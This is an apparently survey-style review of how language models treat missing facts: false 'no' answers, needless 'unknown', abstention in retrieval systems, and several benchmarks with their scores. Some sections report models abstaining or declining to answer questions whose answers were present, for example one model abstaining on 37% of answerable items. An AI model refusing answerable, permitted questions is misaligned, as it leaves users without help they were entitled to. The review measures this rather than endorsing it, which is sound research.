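| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, certificate | 95.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, no rule | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, certificate | 100.0% | 98.9% | 1.9% |

Given the same rule and the same titles, Qwen never answered "no", while Gemma almost always did. The certificate corrected both models when they saw one whole collection or all the titles. Only Qwen also scored well on the selections (91.7%), although with the same prompt it had scored 18.6% on implicitly partial evidence from invented documents. The bias towards "no" on partial evidence is therefore common but not universal, and a model's results on invented documents do not predict its score on a particular kind of real document.

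The selection was still at least as hard as the single complete collection in all 15 combinations of model and prompt that Min and colleagues ran on proceedings. In 12 of them, the difference was too large to attribute to sampling error.

The models did much better on the drug labels once they had the rule and reasoned step by step. They were right at least 94.8% of the time with the full section, every time with the single subsection, and 85.0% to 100% of the time with the Highlights. The Highlights contain a statement that they do not include all the information needed to use the drug, so the Highlights result fits the high scores for explicit wording in the invented documents.

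### Claim checking with the evidence removed

In CROWN-QA, the evidence always comes from the kind of source where the missing fact might appear. A search can also return passages that merely resemble the question. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. For each claim, they removed the relevant evidence and gave the model eight or more short items written for other claims and chosen for their similar wording. The model could answer that the items supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or contained too little information.

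Qwen 3.5 correctly left most of the 300 claims undecided. The 9-billion-parameter version reached a verdict on 43, calling 32 refuted and 11 supported. The 27-billion-parameter version reached a verdict on 21, calling 14 refuted and 7 supported.

The smaller model, a compressed copy of the Qwen model in CROWN-QA, answered "refuted" for about 11% of the claims. In CROWN-QA, the Qwen model answered "no" in 37.2% of the cases that called for "unknown". The comparison is rough because the prompts and the available answers differ, but it suggests that a model is more likely to answer "no" when the passage seems likely to contain the missing fact.

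Not all 43 verdicts were mistakes, since 27 agreed with the fact-checkers. Some of the leftover items may have been relevant to the claim, or the model may have used knowledge from its training despite an instruction to use only the items. For the larger model, 17 of the 21 verdicts agreed with the fact-checkers.

A model can also answer "no" because it mistakes an irrelevant passage for a denial. In one procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, two copies of the model propose quotations for or against a claim, and another copy audits them. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An item of evidence written for an unrelated news story named a prank website, React 365, as the source of a statement. Both proposers quoted this passage as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed. A note on the completeness of the evidence would not have helped, because the model took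 the passage itself as a denial. When asked directly, without the procedure, both sizes of the model left the claim undecided.

The larger model's caution also made it less accurate when the packets contained the relevant evidence. It answered "not enough information" for 151 of these claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model, and was right about 156, compared with 186. For example, it declined to confirm that two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. Pavlíček and colleagues observe that the models differed in how readily they decided, but didn't really separate the packets with evidence from those without. Similarly, the cautious prompt in CROWN-QA made Qwen say "no" less often whether or not the evidence was complete.

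Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, found little sign of a bias towards refuting claims. They tested three older small models on 1,025 clinical claims, giving them five sentences for each claim from a source that did not settle it. Qwen3 8B correctly answered "not enough evidence" for 96% of the claims, Llama 3.1 8B for 93% and Mistral 7B for 80%. When the models did reach a verdict, it was usually that the sentences supported the claim.

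The prompt probably contributed to these good results by explaining when to answer "not enough evidence". According to *LLMpedia* (2026), a model that judges claims without an explicit rule tends to confuse evidence that does not mention something with evidence that refutes it.

The software around a model can also cause missing evidence to be reported as contradiction. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues compared the language models with a smaller, specialised model that rates whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is neutral. Their system labelled 531 of the 1,025 unsettled claims as contradicted and 447 as supported. But for 61.5% of these errors, more than 90% of the weighted probability was on "neutral". The formula that combined the ratings compared only support and contradiction, so a claim could be labelled as contradicted because contradiction scored slightly higher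 than support.

### "No" and "not documented" in hospital records

A hospital may need to know whether a patient's record rules out a problem or just doesn't mention it. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used two OpenAI models, gpt-5.4-nano and the larger gpt-5.4, to fill in 17 fields from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The fields included whether the patient lived alone and whether they had a long-term cognitive impairment. The model had to answer "yes", "no" if the summary explicitly ruled the thing out, or "not documented" if it did not address it.

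Murin wrote three prompts with different styles, all of which warned that silence does not mean "no". On 6,500 summaries, the smaller model's answers differed between prompts in these ways:

| Disagreement between two prompts | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

The model therefore rarely contradicted itself outright about whether something was present. Most of the instability was in whether the summary had denied it or had not mentioned it.

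The study does not measure how often the model answered "no" when a summary was silent, because nobody checked the answers against the summaries. When one prompt produces "no" and another "not documented", the model may have treated silence as a denial under the first prompt or missed a real denial under the second. There are some signs that it treated silence as a denial. Murin had a model revise one of the prompts because its answers often differed from those of the other two. The revised prompt tells the model not to answer "no" merely because the hospital stay looks uncomplicated or the patient seems mentally clear. Even after the revision, the model more often recorded a patient's mental state as intact under that prompt when another prompt had produced "not documented".

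The prompts may have caused some of the disagreement. One told the model to record "no" for long-term cognitive impairment if a patient had been delirious but did not have dementia, while another allowed either "no" or "not documented" in that case.

The larger model's answers were no more consistent across prompts than the smaller model's. Murin measured agreement between prompts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger one. When "no" and "not documented" were counted as the same answer, the medians rose to 0.81 and 0.91 respectively. The larger model was therefore more consistent about whether a problem was present, but not when it also had to distinguish problems the documents denied from those they didn't mention.

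### Do the results apply to stronger models?

The main results come from small models, and there appears to be no comparable test of the strongest current ones. Belardinelli and colleagues tested explicitly stated rules, but on models from the DeepSeek V4, Mistral and Llama 4 families rather than the strongest current ones.

The two studies that compared model sizes give no reason to assume that scale alone solves the problem. The 27-billion-parameter model reached fewer verdicts without evidence partly because it reached fewer verdicts of any kind, and gpt-5.4 was no more consistent than its smaller version at distinguishing "no" from "not documented". Stronger models may well do better, though, because recognizing that a highlights digest omits things takes only ordinary knowledge, and small models already apply the completeness rule almost perfectly when the text is explicit.

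## Can models follow a stated rule for missing facts?

In CROWN-QA, a model often had to infer from a source's name whether the source was complete. Other tests instead give the model a rule for treating missing facts. Small and mid-range models still make many mistakes on these tests, usually by answering "unknown" when the rule calls for "no". Two stronger models have followed stated rules almost without error.

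### One fixed rule, then two

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained a language model on RuleTaker, a collection of true-or-false questions about short sets of facts and rules in English. (This is Peter Clark, not the Clark who proposed negation as failure.) Every question used the closed-world assumption, which the model had to learn from examples. In one set, Bob is big and round, and anyone who is young and round is kind. The right answer to "Bob is kind" is "false", because nothing in the set implies that Bob is young. The model answered about 99% of the questions correctly.

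A version of the model trained only on looking up stated facts learned to treat every unstated fact as false, including facts that followed from the rules. It got only about one in ten questions right when the proof took four or five steps. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that a proof needed, the correct answer changed from "true" to "false", but even the fully trained model changed its answer only 81% of the time.

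The closed-world assumption can also conflict with how people read ordinary sentences. Clark and colleagues themselves give the example of a text that contains only the rule that a car without gas does not work. The model concludes that the car is not working, because nothing in the text proves that the car has gas.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) has a closed-world and an open-world version of these questions. The same statement about the same text, such as "Bob is kind", can be "false" in the first and "unknown" in the second. The two versions do not match throughout, because the researchers generated new texts where negation was involved. On questions without a proof, their models were right at least 99% of the time in both versions. But each model learned one assumption from its training data, so the results show that models can learn either assumption but do not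 show that they can switch when a prompt tells them to.

Tafjord and colleagues also trained a model to identify missing facts that would settle an unknown statement. In one example, the text does not establish that Dave is rough, but this would follow if Dave were young or smart. The model listed exactly the right facts for about 94% of such statements. An assistant with this ability could tell a user what to look for next.

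### One scenario under three assumptions

ClosureBench tests whether a model can switch between different assumptions about missing facts. Each of its 320 scenarios contains facts, rules, explicit denials and a statement to judge. Belardinelli and colleagues present every scenario three times, changing only the assumption, for a total of 960 questions. The prompt states the assumption and lists the predicates for which the record is complete.

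In one scenario, the record states that a piece of software called Service F passed its unit tests. A rule allows a service to go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record doesn't mention approval. The model has to decide whether Service F may go into production:

| Assumption | What the prompt declares complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | nothing | unknown |
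| Closed world | all five predicates in the scenario | false |
| Local closed world | approvals and permissions to deploy | false |

Under the local assumption, the answer is "false" because the record is complete for permissions as well as approvals, and this permission is neither in the record nor derivable from it. Completeness about approvals alone would not justify that answer. The rule gives one way to get permission but doesn't exclude others, so a service without approval might still have permission.

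A model could ignore the assumption and still get a good overall score. In 128 control scenarios, the record proves or explicitly denies the statement, so the answer never changes. In the other 192, the core scenarios, the fact is missing. The answer is then "unknown" in the open world and "false" in the closed world. Under the local assumption it is "false" in half of the core scenarios and "unknown" in the rest. A model that always treats missing facts as unknown would get these questions right:

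- all 384 questions in the control scenarios (128 × 3)
- all 192 open-world questions in the core scenarios
- 96 of the 192 local closed-world questions in the core scenarios

That is 672 out of 960, or 70%. But the model would get the closed-world question wrong in every core scenario, so its core switch accuracy, the share of core scenarios in which it answers all three versions correctly, would be 0%. A model that always treats missing facts as false would get the same two scores.

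Belardinelli and colleagues ran six models three times each. The last two columns cover the local closed-world questions about missing facts:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Core switch accuracy | Right when the predicate was complete ("false") | Right when it was open ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
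| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Llama 4 Scout was barely more accurate overall than a model that ignores the assumption. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, which suggests that the questions are clear enough to answer.

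The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium often answered "unknown" about a missing fact when the prompt declared its predicate complete. This was their main error, and they never treated a missing fact as false when the prompt left its predicate open. The error accounts for essentially all of Mistral Medium's failures in core scenarios. It was right about every open predicate but only 57% of the complete ones, which limited it to at most 78.5% of the core scenarios, exactly its score. The prompt for Service F even states that a missing fact is false if its predicate is complete, with no explicit denial needed.

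Models found it easier to treat every predicate as closed than to treat only some of them that way. The lowest score on the closed-world questions was 69.3%, including the control scenarios, which means that even the weakest model got about half of the core questions right. By comparison, Llama 4 Scout got 4.5% right on locally complete predicates.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also followed the assumption less reliably than its overall accuracy suggests. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered its overall accuracy by only 3 points but its core switch accuracy from 77.4% to 61.1%.

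### Actions, sources and updates

Three further tests make the scenarios more like an agent's work. In Ask/Act, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. For Service F, it should ask under the open-world assumption and deny under the other two.

SourceScope divides the evidence between a source that is complete for certain predicates and one that is partial. The model must answer the question, choose the right source and state how it treated the missing fact.

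ClosureShift consists of 100 three-turn conversations. No predicates are complete in the first turn, all are in the second, and only some are in the third. In half of the conversations, the predicate in question is still complete in the third turn, so the answer should stay "false".

The table shows how often each model made the main errors:

| Model | Asked for information instead of denying | Treated a complete source as open | Treated a partial source as complete | Withdrew a "false" that still held |
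|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.6% | 71.1% | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| Mistral Small | 39.0% | 77.0% | 8.5% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.1% | 4.7% | 29.7% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 14.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.4% | 28.6% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these errors are under-closure, but DeepSeek V4 Flash is an exception. In the basic test, it never treated a missing fact as false when the predicate was open, but with two sources, it treated the partial source as complete almost 30% of the time and rarely made the opposite mistake. A model's bias can therefore reverse when the format of the question changes.

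In SourceScope, a model could answer correctly without using the sources correctly. Mistral Medium gave the right answer 91.6% of the time, but only 79.3% of its responses also identified the right source and treated the missing fact correctly.

In ClosureShift, the models almost always changed their answers when they should, but several also changed answers that were still correct. Suppose we tell an assistant that a company's files are complete, then correct this to say that they are complete only for contracts. The assistant should still answer "no" when asked about a contract that isn't in the files, but Llama 4 Scout withdrew this kind of answer nearly every time. Perhaps some models treat the correction as cancelling the closed-world assumption entirely.

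Belardinelli and colleagues generated the scenarios from templates, and the prompts read more like a logic exercise than a company's files. The tests measure whether models follow a stated assumption, not how they would handle ordinary documents.

### One program, four readings of "not"

The rules in ClosureBench have no "not" in their conditions, so the closed-world assumption gives a single answer. When rules contain "not", different accounts of negation can give different answers. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) built NAF-Bench from programs with such rules to test whether models can follow whichever account the prompt names.

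The benchmark uses four readings. One is the search that Prolog performs, and another is the well-founded model. The other two use stable models. Under the credulous reading, a statement counts as true if it is true in at least one stable model, while under the sceptical reading it must be true in all of them. The correct answers for each reading came from solvers, which are programs that compute them exactly.

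Their main example has four rules, and the question is whether a is true:

- a if b
- b if not c
- c if not d
- d if not b

The program has no stable model, because both possible values of b lead to a contradiction. If b is false, the last rule makes d true. Nothing then makes c true, so the second rule makes b true. If b is true, c must be false, because the only rule for b requires it. Then d must be true, because otherwise the third rule would produce c. But the only rule for d requires b to be false.

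| Reading | Is a true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog's search | no answer | proving b leads to c, then d, then b again, without end |
| Well-founded model | undefined | b, c and d depend on one another through "not", and a depends on b |
| Credulous | no | there is no stable model in which a is true |
| Sceptical | yes | there is no stable model in which a is false |

The sceptical "yes" is only vacuously true, just as "every unicorn in the office is blue" is true because there are no unicorns in the office. It still follows from the definition, so a model that follows the stated reading should answer "yes".

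The main test used 120 longer programs. In 30 of them there is no loop and all four readings agree, while the other 90 contain loops that make the readings differ. The scores are percentages of correct answers across all 120:

| Model | Prolog's search | Well-founded | Credulous | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
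| o4-mini | 100 | 81 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 | 74 | 72 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43 | 31 | 72 | 64 |
| Llama3-8B | 31 | 36 | 62 | 67 |

The perfect scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that strong models can apply quite technical rules for missing facts, at least in programs of this size. Both models would probably do well on ClosureBench, where the rules are much simpler, though Belardinelli and colleagues did not test either one.

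OpenAI's o4-mini had trouble carrying "undefined" through a chain of statements. It typically recognised that a loop left one statement undefined, but then treated the next as false, instead of undefined, because its condition had not been met. Its 81% score includes the 30 programs without loops. If it got all of those right, it got only 67 of the 90 undefined cases right, or 74%.

The three open-weight models did much worse. Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 gave a definite "yes" or "no" in more than 70% of the undefined cases they answered. For DeepSeek-R1, this partly reflects how it reported its answers. Bao and colleagues found that it reached "undefined" in its written reasoning in 80% of these cases but chose the matching option in only 26%.

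The difficulty came mainly from the loops. Llama3-8B was right 78% of the time on programs without loops and at most 51% of the time on any type with them. Making the programs longer or wider had no consistent effect on the open models.

Some correct answers were also accidental. In the 30 programs like the example above, Llama3-8B gave the right sceptical answer, "yes", 25 times, but it never mentioned that there was no stable model, which is the only reason "yes" is correct. It gave the right credulous answer, "no", only twice. It seems to have reached "yes" by following the rules forward without noticing the loop.

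These open models are also old, and newer ones can do better. The open model Gemma4-31B scored 98.7% under the well-founded reading and 77.9% under the sceptical one on a separate public set of programs, some of which require searching through many combinations.

### When the prompt names no reading

Bao and colleagues also gave the models the same 120 programs without saying which reading to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer for every program. They gave a definite answer if a loop had at least one consistent solution and all its solutions led to that answer. Otherwise they replied that the answer could not be determined.

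A model following this policy on the earlier program about two offices would leave open which office has the file but answer "yes" to whether the company has it. The policy is sensible, but it doesn't match any of the four readings in the test. It differs from the sceptical reading when there is no solution, and from the well-founded reading when every solution gives the same answer. A user who needs a particular reading therefore has to ask for it, even with a strong model.

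The other models were less consistent. On the 30 programs without loops, where the answer is "yes" under every reading, o4-mini replied 18 times that the answer could not be determined, Qwen2.5-coder 20 times and DeepSeek-R1 22 times. But on some programs with loops, the two open models usually gave a definite "yes" where the stronger models declined to answer.

The order of the rules does not affect the correct answers, but it often changed the open models' answers. Bao and colleagues presented each of 160 combinations of program and reading with its rules in four orders. The open models gave inconsistent answers for 54% to 67% of the combinations, compared with 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the story around the rules, for example from a sensor alarm to an audit, changed the open models' answers in 23% to 41% of cases. This sensitivity would be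 a problem in RAG, where the order of the passages depends on how the search ranks them.

### "Unknown" as unfinished reasoning

Models sometimes answer "unknown" by mistake because they fail to work out that the text implies a statement is false, not because they misapply a rule about missing facts.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, tested eight model configurations on 2,880 logic problems. The problems use the open-world reading, so a conclusion counts as false only if the premises contradict it. The table shows how often five of the configurations confused the two:

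| Model | False, but answered "unknown" | Unknown, but answered "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 87.7% | 0.4% |

In one problem, the premises together imply that no animal without stripes both builds nests and has webbed feet. The conclusion says that such an animal exists, so it is false. Even with high reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed the contradiction and answered "unknown", on the grounds that the premises neither established nor ruled out such an animal. Zheng and colleagues attribute errors like this to insufficient reasoning, and the large difference between the two settings of GPT-5.4 supports that explanation.

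In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 14 older models. Their benchmark, ASPBench, includes questions about programs with both default and strong negation, where "false" requires a proof of the strong negation. "Unknown" was the right answer to 26.6% of these questions, but the models gave it 47.2% of the time. They rarely confused "true" with "false".

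Ren and colleagues interpret this as caution: models answer "unknown" rather than risk a plain contradiction. But a model that stops halfway through a proof would produce the same pattern. The strongest models in the study scored about 98% on these questions, so most of the extra "unknown" answers must have come from weaker models, which fits unfinished proofs at least as well as caution.

Unfinished reasoning is less likely to explain the errors in ClosureBench. Its proofs are short, and the models that failed to treat facts missing from complete predicates as false rarely erred in the control scenarios. These models seem to have recognised that the fact was missing but applied the wrong assumption to it.

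### Why the errors differ from those in CROWN-QA

Under-closure was the more common error in ClosureBench, while over-closure was more common in CROWN-QA when models had to infer a source's coverage. One possible explanation is that models rely more on how complete the evidence looks than on what the prompt declares about it. A list of conference titles looks as if it would include any matching paper, so models may answer "no" when none appears, even if the list is only a digest. The record for Service F looks unfinished because it contains only one fact and no approval, so models may answer "unknown" even though the prompt declares the record complete.

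This interpretation draws on different models and tasks, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. When CROWN-QA's texts stated their own coverage, small models that were given the rule and reasoned step by step got nearly every pair right, with little under-closure. DeepSeek V4 Flash also over-closed in SourceScope, where the prompt identified the partial source.

Other differences between the tests could contribute. CROWN-QA offers two answers for a missing fact, whereas ClosureBench offers three and requires the model to check a list of predicates. The ClosureBench prompt also puts the answer before the rationale, which may leave some models little room to reason first. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models the same facts and the same declaration of completeness, and varying only whether the facts look like a full list.

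Until then, a company that adds completeness statements to its assistant's prompts should check for needless "unknown"s as well as false "no"s.

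## When the answer is missing, do models guess, abstain or rely on memory?

A false "no" is only one possible response to missing evidence. Suppose the purchasing manager asks "Which year was the supplier fined?" and none of the five passages mentions a fine. A model could:

- invent a year
- give a year it learned in training, which may be right
- abstain
- deny that there was a fine

The denial is over-closure again, although the question wasn't yes-or-no. The justified answer is "unknown" because the files don't show whether a regulator fined the supplier, let alone when.

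In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) give examples of three of these responses. They asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in the computer game Minecraft. The answer is 4, but the item was added to the game after the date of the documents the models could search. Gemma 4 31B abstained, noting that its passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and so would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without any passages, answered 8.

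### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether retrieved passages contain enough information to answer a question, whereas earlier studies mostly examined whether the passages were relevant to it. Their paper, *Sufficient Context*, defines context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in the passages. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so a rater can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

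*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between sufficient and merely relevant passages with a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "page not found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what the error means is relevant but insufficient.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult cases as sufficient or insufficient. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example, and its labels matched the human ones 93% of the time. This let them label much larger collections automatically. The table shows how five models did on the cases that people had labelled, in per cent:

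| Model | Sufficient: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

All five models abstained much more often when the context was insufficient, but they also gave more wrong answers. Only 52 cases had insufficient context, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

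Retrieval also made models abstain less overall. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages often contain the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions with insufficient passages, and those questions may be harder.

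On the larger collections, models were right in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from what the models had learned in training, either directly or by filling a gap in the passages. On yes-or-no questions, a guess could also be right half the time. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the model did answer, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%.

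Under the definition of sufficient context, a complete register that does not list the supplier justifies the answer "no". But the study did not test whether the automatic rater can distinguish a complete register from a partial one.

### Counting what the model remembers

DeclineCraft allows models to answer from memory as well as from passages, so it counts an abstention as correct only if neither source can supply the answer. Thakur and colleagues built its searchable collection from the Minecraft Wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions answerable from this collection and 300 about facts from pages created later. They also asked models the 300 questions without retrieval and found no evidence that the models had seen the newer pages in training.

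They tested 27 models, 13 of them with "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) both on and off, which made 40 configurations. These are the average responses to the 300 unanswerable questions:

| What the model received | Abstained | Denied that the thing exists | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% |
| Five passages from one search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% |
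| Up to two further rounds of searching | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% |

Here one search more than tripled correct abstention and raised the share of answerable questions that models attempted from 90.6% to 97.3%. Further searches reversed part of the gain in abstention and barely improved accuracy on answerable questions, from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, when asked about the types of "Sulfur Cube", a newly added creature, GPT-OSS 120B abstained after one search. After more searching, it found a page about Magma Cubes and described those as if the two were the same.

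Retrieval can also make models abstain when they shouldn't. In *MuninAI* (2026), Qwen3.6 abstained on 74.9% of questions when given five research abstracts and on 22.6% without them. It also scored worse with the abstracts. When the search missed the relevant document, the model treated the abstracts as authoritative and did not answer from memory.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the system is for. A company may want only answers it can trace to its files, and would then not want a year recalled from training, even if it is right. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt that allowed answers only from the passage provided. Models then declined to answer 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. In only 46% of the answerable cases was the passage the one the question was based on, so many of the refusals in those cases followed the instruction.

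### Is a denial a kind of abstention?

Thakur and colleagues count denials as errors, even though the denied item did not exist when the collection was made. Under the containment rule, the wiki may cover the game almost completely up to March 2025, but a player asking today wants to know about the current version, so the evidence covers the wrong period. The prompt did not warn models that the game might have changed, and a warning might have prevented some denials.

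Counting denials as abstentions changes how models compare. With one search, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Including denials would raise these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%. The models would then look similarly cautious, although Qwen3.5 was much more likely to assert that something doesn't exist.

Without retrieval, turning on thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. Over half of the lost abstentions became denials, and the decline disappears if denials are counted as abstentions. With one search, thinking made almost no difference on average.

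*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline on 20 collections of questions, some with false assumptions or missing details. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These models are now old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related pattern across six model families. Overall, the ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning models tended to do worse on the unanswerable ones.

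### Abstaining when the answer is there

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, measured both correct and needless abstention on 114 questions about fictional companies and products. Of these, 54 have an answer in the documents. Another 54 are the same questions with the relevant documents removed, and the last six have contradictory or cut-off evidence. The table gives some of the results for the English version:

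| Model | Abstained correctly | Abstained although the answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best abstention score but also abstained needlessly on 20 of the 54 answerable questions. Its rate was lower in Japanese, which brings the average to 25.9%. GPT-5, however, abstained correctly almost as often with far fewer needless abstentions, while Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on both. Models often abstained when the test split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, even though all the pieces were there.

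Needless abstention also occurs in commercial systems. According to *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), it accounted for a third of one RAG product's failures in pilot runs.

A model may abstain often whether or not the right answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. Some abstentions may have been reasonable, since a model might not know the answer even when it is listed. Still, a model's general tendency to abstain affected its score much more than whether the right answer was listed.

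### Missing and misleading passages

A passage can also support a wrong answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separated this problem from missing evidence by giving three small models the same questions with four kinds of evidence:

- **Supportive:** all five passages come from the question's known sources.
- **Degraded:** three do, and the other two are similar passages without the answer.
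- **Missing:** all five are similar passages without the answer.
- **Misleading:** one source passage has its answer replaced with a wrong one, and the other four lack the answer.

One misleading passage replaces Tami Lynn with Anne Archer as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The models should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two.

When Setiawan told the models to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. Of the answers based on misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted error. The models answered about as often with degraded passages (79.0%) as with supportive ones (79.3%).

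Setiawan also tried other instructions and two automatic checks:

| Method | Answered with supportive passages | Answered with misleading passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 54.7% | 14.0% |

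The checks against memory prevented most of the misled answers but discarded many correct ones. They can also fail when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage.

The altered passage is sufficient context by Joren and colleagues' definition because it supports a plausible answer, so these misled answers are not failures to notice missing information. A model told to rely on the passages has some justification for answering "Anne Archer", just as a "no" based on a faulty register can be justified but false. As Setiawan points out, models are instructed to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, not when it is incorrect.

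### Models tuned to abstain

Developers can train models to abstain more often. Thakur and colleagues tested two versions of Trust-Align, trained to answer only from retrieved documents, and the model from *Abstain-R1* (2026), trained to reply "I don't know" and explain what is missing. Trust-Align 7B correctly abstained on 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 57.0% for the model it was built from. But its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 57.9% to 24.5%, because it attempted only 42.7% of them. On those it attempted, it was almost as accurate as the original (57.4% compared with 60.5%).

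Thakur and colleagues describe this as a move "along the trade-off rather than beyond it". A real improvement would mean abstaining on more unanswerable questions without attempting fewer answerable ones. They compared the tuned models with the best combinations of correct abstention and attempted answers among the 40 other configurations. Abstain-R1 reached 87.7% correct abstention while attempting 73.1% of the answerable questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its abstention score and attempted 78.7%. Trust-Align scored higher on abstention only by attempting far fewer questions than any other model.

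A rough calculation shows that the tuning did little to help Trust-Align 7B choose which questions to answer. The original model's accuracy figures imply that it attempted about 96% of the answerable questions. If we replaced a random 55% of its answers with abstentions, it would attempt as few questions as Trust-Align, abstain correctly on about 81% of the unanswerable ones, and have an accuracy of about 26%. Trust-Align abstained correctly on more of the unanswerable questions (89.7%), but its accuracy was slightly lower.

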